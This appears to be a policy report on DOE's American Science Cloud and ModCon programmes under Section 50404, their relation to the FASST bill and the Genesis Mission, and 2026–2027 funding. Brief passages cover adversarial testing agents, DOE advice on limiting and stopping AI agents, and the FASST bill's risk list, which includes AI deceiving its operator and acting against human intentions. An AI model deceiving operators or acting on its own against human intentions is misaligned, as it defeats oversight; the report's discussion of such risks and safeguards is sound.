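Agent workflows, data discovery and model evaluations are probably not yet available through the American Science Cloud (AmSC) gateway. AmSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them among the services provided, but its *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page, which is more specific, describes all three as "planned but not yet active".

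AmSC had planned that after nine months an early agent system would be able to find data, train a model and use it across several sites without help. OPAL ran agents on AmSC in the spring, but the OPAL team wrote them and deployed them with other DOE software. AmSC's target for the end of the first year was a "minimum viable product" in a "pre-production" environment, so it would not have been ready for general use by 30 September 2026 even if it had kept to schedule.

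By April, ModCon had collected more than 330 "cards", which describe AI models and agents but don't give access to them. The cards cover models from the wider research community as well as DOE's. ModCon has published some things that anyone can use, including templates for the cards and a set of instructions that Claude can follow to do scientific tasks. In November, ModCon's main web page, *Transformational AI and Data*, still marked the guide for outside contributors as "upcoming".

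Under the evaluation group's design, a team registers a model and a benchmark, which consists of a task, data and a way of scoring. The test software then runs the model, records its errors and checks for answers that break known constraints, such as physical laws. Experts are to review the results before they count. ModCon had not published scores from this process by its April town hall.

### Safety and security work

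ModCon's safety group, led by Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is building agents that inspect other teams' models. The first agent reads a model's code, design and sample outputs, and writes a file for the other agents. One of them estimates how uncertain the model's answers are, another attacks the model to find weaknesses, another defends it, and another tries to explain why it gives particular outputs. A team can run the checks on a laptop or automatically whenever its code changes.

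The group says it aims to "guarantee safety and security" across the life of a scientific model. No set of tests can guarantee that, and ModCon reported no results from the agents in April. However, five model teams named adversarial evaluation, or testing by deliberate attack, among their main research needs.

The Department of Energy's advice on agents is more cautious. The department tells Genesis teams to begin with "the lowest level of autonomy that solves the problem", which may be an ordinary script. An agent's first task should be read-only, in a copy of the project that the team can restore. If the agent does something unexpected, the team should stop it, keep the logs and reduce its permissions before trying again.

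Every request to a language model goes through the gateway, so AmSC can limit use and keep records there. A gateway failure would stop OPAL's agent, but the hourly image processing would continue. In March, a group of DOE experts was still working out how to vet users and protect the platform, which may partly explain why AmSC opened to so few people.

### Disputes over the design

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) objects to the purpose of this kind of programme, arguing that national security and industrial competition set the Genesis Mission's priorities and timetable, rather than the needs of scientists. ModCon says it pursues open research that "the commercial market is unlikely to supply". The model teams' topics partly support the criticism, since many teams work on energy, minerals and chips, but others study cosmology and quantum magnets, which have little immediate commercial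 use.

A more technical disagreement is about which models to start from. *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Foundation for American Innovation's reply to DOE's request for information, recommended fine-tuning language and reasoning models for science. The SYNAPS-I team did save effort by adapting general models, but these were vision models because the project works with images.

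*Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) calls for services that keep models running for long periods and respond quickly, since an experiment can't wait in a supercomputer queue. OPAL's two-hour delays show the need for such services. AmSC plans to offer one, and the paper urges physicists to work with AmSC while it is still taking shape.

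## How the provision relates to FASST and the Genesis Mission

Section 50404 pays for a small part of what DOE had proposed a year earlier under the name FASST. Less than five months after the Act became law, President Trump created the much larger Genesis Mission, and DOE made AmSC and ModCon part of it. DOE's budget documents record the connection with Genesis, but the evidence for a connection with FASST is mostly that the provision and the proposal have similar content.

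### What FASST would have been

FASST stands for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. DOE proposed it in 2024 as one central AI programme for the whole department, including its nuclear weapons branch. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* would have given it a legal basis. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill in July 2024, when Manchin chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. It divided FASST into four parts:

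- collecting, curating and distributing data for training AI
- developing and buying computers
- building safe and trustworthy models
- adapting those models to problems in science, energy and national security

DOE would have had 180 days to set up the programme and three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, which are large general models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. The bill defined foundation models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and its definition of frontier AI included models with more than a trillion. At those sizes, DOE would have been working on the same scale as commercial developers.

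Under FASST, the national laboratories would have run at least eight research centres, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. The centres alone would have cost at least $240 million a year, compared with $150 million in total under Section 50404. A tenth of FASST's money was for education and training, and DOE was to hire at least 500 researchers.

The bill would also have created a separate programme to evaluate and reduce the risks of AI. The programme would have had to cover at least seven risks, including the ability of an AI system to help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, to deceive its operator, and to act on its own against human intentions. DOE would have reported to Congress every year on progress and spending.

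The FASST bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in later bills. Section 50404 directly appropriates $150 million, one-eightieth of that total.

AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, so FASST never got its legal basis or its $2.4 billion a year.

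### What Executive Order 14363 requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, "Launching the Genesis Mission", on 24 November 2025. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models for particular fields, AI agents and automated laboratories. The order's deadlines run from the day of signing.

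| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the federal computing, storage and networking available |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review which laboratories can run experiments directed by AI |
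| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

DOE only had to "seek" to demonstrate the platform by the August deadline, and only as far as its appropriations allowed. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that DOE had unveiled the platform within the mission's first year. The mission's goals had also grown to include doubling the productivity and impact of American research and development.

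The Constitution gives Congress the power to appropriate money, so the executive order that created Genesis couldn't fund it. DOE had to start the mission with funds that Congress had already provided, and Section 50404 was a convenient source because its purpose closely matched that of Genesis. A later president could revoke the order without Congress, but DOE's duties under Section 50404 would remain until Congress repealed them.

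### Comparing the three

| | FASST, as in the 2024 bill | Section 50404 | Genesis Mission, as ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Bill that lapsed in January 2025 | Act of Congress, July 2025 | Executive order, November 2025 |
| Money | Permission for $2.4 billion a year for five years | $150 million, appropriated directly | None of its own |
| Data | Curate DOE data and critical outside datasets | Curate DOE data | Combine federal, academic and company data |
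| Computing | Develop and buy new machines | Share models through a science cloud | Join supercomputers and secure clouds in one platform |
| Models | Best-in-class foundation models within three years | "Seed efforts" for self-improving models | Foundation models for particular fields, and AI agents |
| Industry role | Partner in all four parts | Partner in curating data | Research agreements and shared facilities |
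| Safety testing | Programme to evaluate at least seven risks | None required | Security rules for data and users, but no general test of models |

Section 50404 is most similar to FASST in its approach to data. Both have DOE curate its scientific data for AI with help from outside partners. The law's science cloud also resembles the "shared resources" in the FASST bill, which included scientific databases and supercomputers.

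Congress left out the eight centres, the purchase of computers, the training programme, the annual reports and all of the work on AI risk. Section 50404 also omits national security, although the same Act gave the National Nuclear Security Administration $115 million, which funds some work in that area. The law adds two ideas that were not part of the FASST programme in the bill: "self-improving" models and the "American science cloud".

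Genesis brought back more of FASST, including the large computers, the national security work, the automated laboratories and training. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported that DOE announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship in October 2026. The risk programme is the main part of FASST that neither the law nor the order revived. ModCon's safety group does some related work, but DOE could end that work without violating the law or the order.

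### Did Section 50404 come from FASST?

Some signs suggest that Section 50404 and the FASST bill have a common origin. The Senate committee that Manchin had chaired produced Section 50404 a year after he introduced the FASST bill, and Murkowski was still a member. Both texts take their definition of AI from the same 2020 statute. The FASST bill also required its new programme to fit an existing law on DOE's AI research, and the US Code now prints Section 50404 under that law.

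The legal overlaps are weak evidence. Many bills borrow that definition of AI, and editors at the House of Representatives decide where a provision goes in the Code.

A better clue is that the FASST bill directed DOE to base its strategy on two reports from workshops at the national laboratories. Rick Stevens, who now directs ModCon, helped write the earlier one, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). The same group of laboratory scientists had been asking for curated data and scientific models for years, and the bill and the law may have drawn on their ideas separately.

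This makes a shared source likely, but it doesn't show that the drafters based Section 50404 on the FASST bill. The Senate committee presented the section in June 2025 as a new DOE programme. Proving a direct link would require a statement from a drafter or an earlier draft containing FASST's wording.

### How Genesis absorbed the two programmes

DOE calls AmSC and ModCon cornerstones of the Genesis Mission, and says in its 2027 budget request that it launched both under the Act. The dates support this. Nearly eight weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order, AmSC had begun and DOE had committed about two-thirds of the $150 million. Genesis can't have been the reason for those commitments, even though the December awards carry its name.

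Joining Genesis gave the two programmes a better chance of surviving after the law's money expired. It also tied access to AmSC to a Genesis award, although the law gives scientists with no interest in the mission's challenges the same claim to the models as anyone else.

Genesis also makes it harder to judge whether DOE brought industry into the work. The Genesis Mission Consortium, DOE's group for outside partners, grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to around 70 in November, according to Darío Gil, who directs the mission. This growth is good evidence of interest, but the law calls for companies to help curate data, and an organisation can join a consortium without doing so.

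Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that "there's a huge amount of effort that is still required" to make existing datasets ready for AI. The period of availability for Section 50404 had ended about seven weeks earlier.

### The money that came later

In March 2026, DOE invited research teams to apply for $293 million under the Genesis Mission (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). On 22 July, it announced that it had selected nearly 300 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*). The White House gave the exact number as 278 in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

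In October DOE added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million and six smaller "Phase I" awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. The Phase II awards average $13.3 million each and together exceed the $150 million in Section 50404. They probably come from the competition that opened in March, so adding the $159 million to the $293 million would count some money twice.

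Unlike the AmSC and ModCon awards, these awards extend well beyond the laboratories. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads a project to simulate its fusion device, and MIT and Harvard lead others. A Fermilab project to design microchips for extreme conditions resembles the optional microelectronics work in Section 50404. DOE now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence".

| Money | Amount | Compared with $150 million | Form |
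|---|---|---|---|
| Call of March 2026 | $293 million | 2 times | Competitive awards |
| Phase II awards, October 2026 | $159 million | 1.1 times | Competitive awards, probably part of the March call |
| Industry pledges | $2.5 billion | 17 times | Computing, model access, tokens and other support |
| Request for an AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 8 times | Not in the House committee's bill |
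| Senate committee draft for Genesis, 2027 | $467.8 million | 3 times | A ceiling, not yet law |

The industry pledges are the hardest to compare with an appropriation. A company can value free computing at its list price, even if providing it costs much less. The department also can't use free computing time to pay a scientist to clean up old datasets, the kind of work Gil says is still needed.

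The $150 million in Section 50404 is small next to the more than $5 billion that about 15 federal agencies have committed to Genesis. But the money came early, and DOE used it to start the shared services intended for many of the later projects.

### Where the 2027 budget stands

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the request would support three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, named Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and some work on quantum computing. DOE would have taken the money from funds Congress gave it in 2021 for hydrogen projects.

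The House Appropriations Committee's bill would fund only two of the six new offices or accounts in the request, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, and the AI and quantum office is not one of them. The bill would also leave out the proposed transfers from the 2021 infrastructure law, which would have supplied the $1.2 billion. The committee reported the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026), on 22 May.

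This was a rejection of the new office more than of Genesis. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, $125 million above the 2026 level, with more support for AI, particularly Genesis. AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists, noted that the committee supported the mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. Wilkinson reported that the committee also rejected the $1.2 billion and capped funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. As of 23 November, Congress had not passed a final bill for 2027, and DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

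### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Critics worry that the administration is funding AI while cutting the science that AI is supposed to help. Liu wrote that agencies leading the AI work faced significant budget cuts. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that the goal of stronger American science was hard to reconcile with a four-decade decline in public research spending.

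The 2027 budget request gives them good grounds. Zhang found that it would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.14 billion, even though DOE's total budget would grow by 11 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent and basic energy sciences 20 percent, while the division that runs the supercomputers would lose 1 percent.

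The same request is an increase when all the offices under Gil are counted. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* puts their total at $8.38 billion, up $116 million. That is about $1.24 billion more than the Office of Science's $7.14 billion, a difference close to the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office plus $10 million for a new fusion office. Gil's offices would therefore gain overall only because the larger total includes the hydrogen money, most of which is apparently for supercomputers, and research grants would still shrink.

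But this doesn't prove that Genesis caused the cuts. A year earlier, before Genesis existed, the administration had already asked for a 14 percent cut to the Office of Science. The administration justified much of the environmental cut as an end to climate research.

The evidence of diversion is stronger within individual research divisions. DOE proposed less funding for mathematics and computing research and more for AI partnerships and for testbeds leading towards AmSC. Environmental modelling would lose 76 percent of its funding, and the remainder would focus on AI and Genesis. DOE also planned to close a facility that measures the atmosphere and to end most of its data management for Earth and environmental science. Those cuts would work against Section 50404, since AI models need new measurements and people to maintain existing data.

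So far, Congress has not accepted these cuts. The American Public Power Association reported that the House committee defeated an amendment to cut the Office of Science's funding to the requested level, after the Republican chairman of the energy subcommittee strongly opposed it. But funding can still shift from one kind of research to another while the total stays the same. If all $293 million for the call came from the Office of Science's 2026 budget, it would take up about 3.5 percent of it. The loss to other research could be smaller, because some of the winning teams might have received DOE grants anyway.

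In an interview for AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (20 November 2026), Gil denied reports that Genesis was diverting research funds. He told Wilkinson the same month that funding limited the mission and that he was asking Congress for additional investment. His wish for new money is consistent with his denial, but it is little evidence of what DOE has already done with its existing funds. Comparing ordinary research grants in each division before and after November 2025 would provide much better evidence.

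The $150 million is largely outside this dispute, because Congress provided it on top of the yearly spending bills. But if DOE pays for ModCon's second year from the Office of Science's ordinary budget, ModCon will compete for money with the office's other research.
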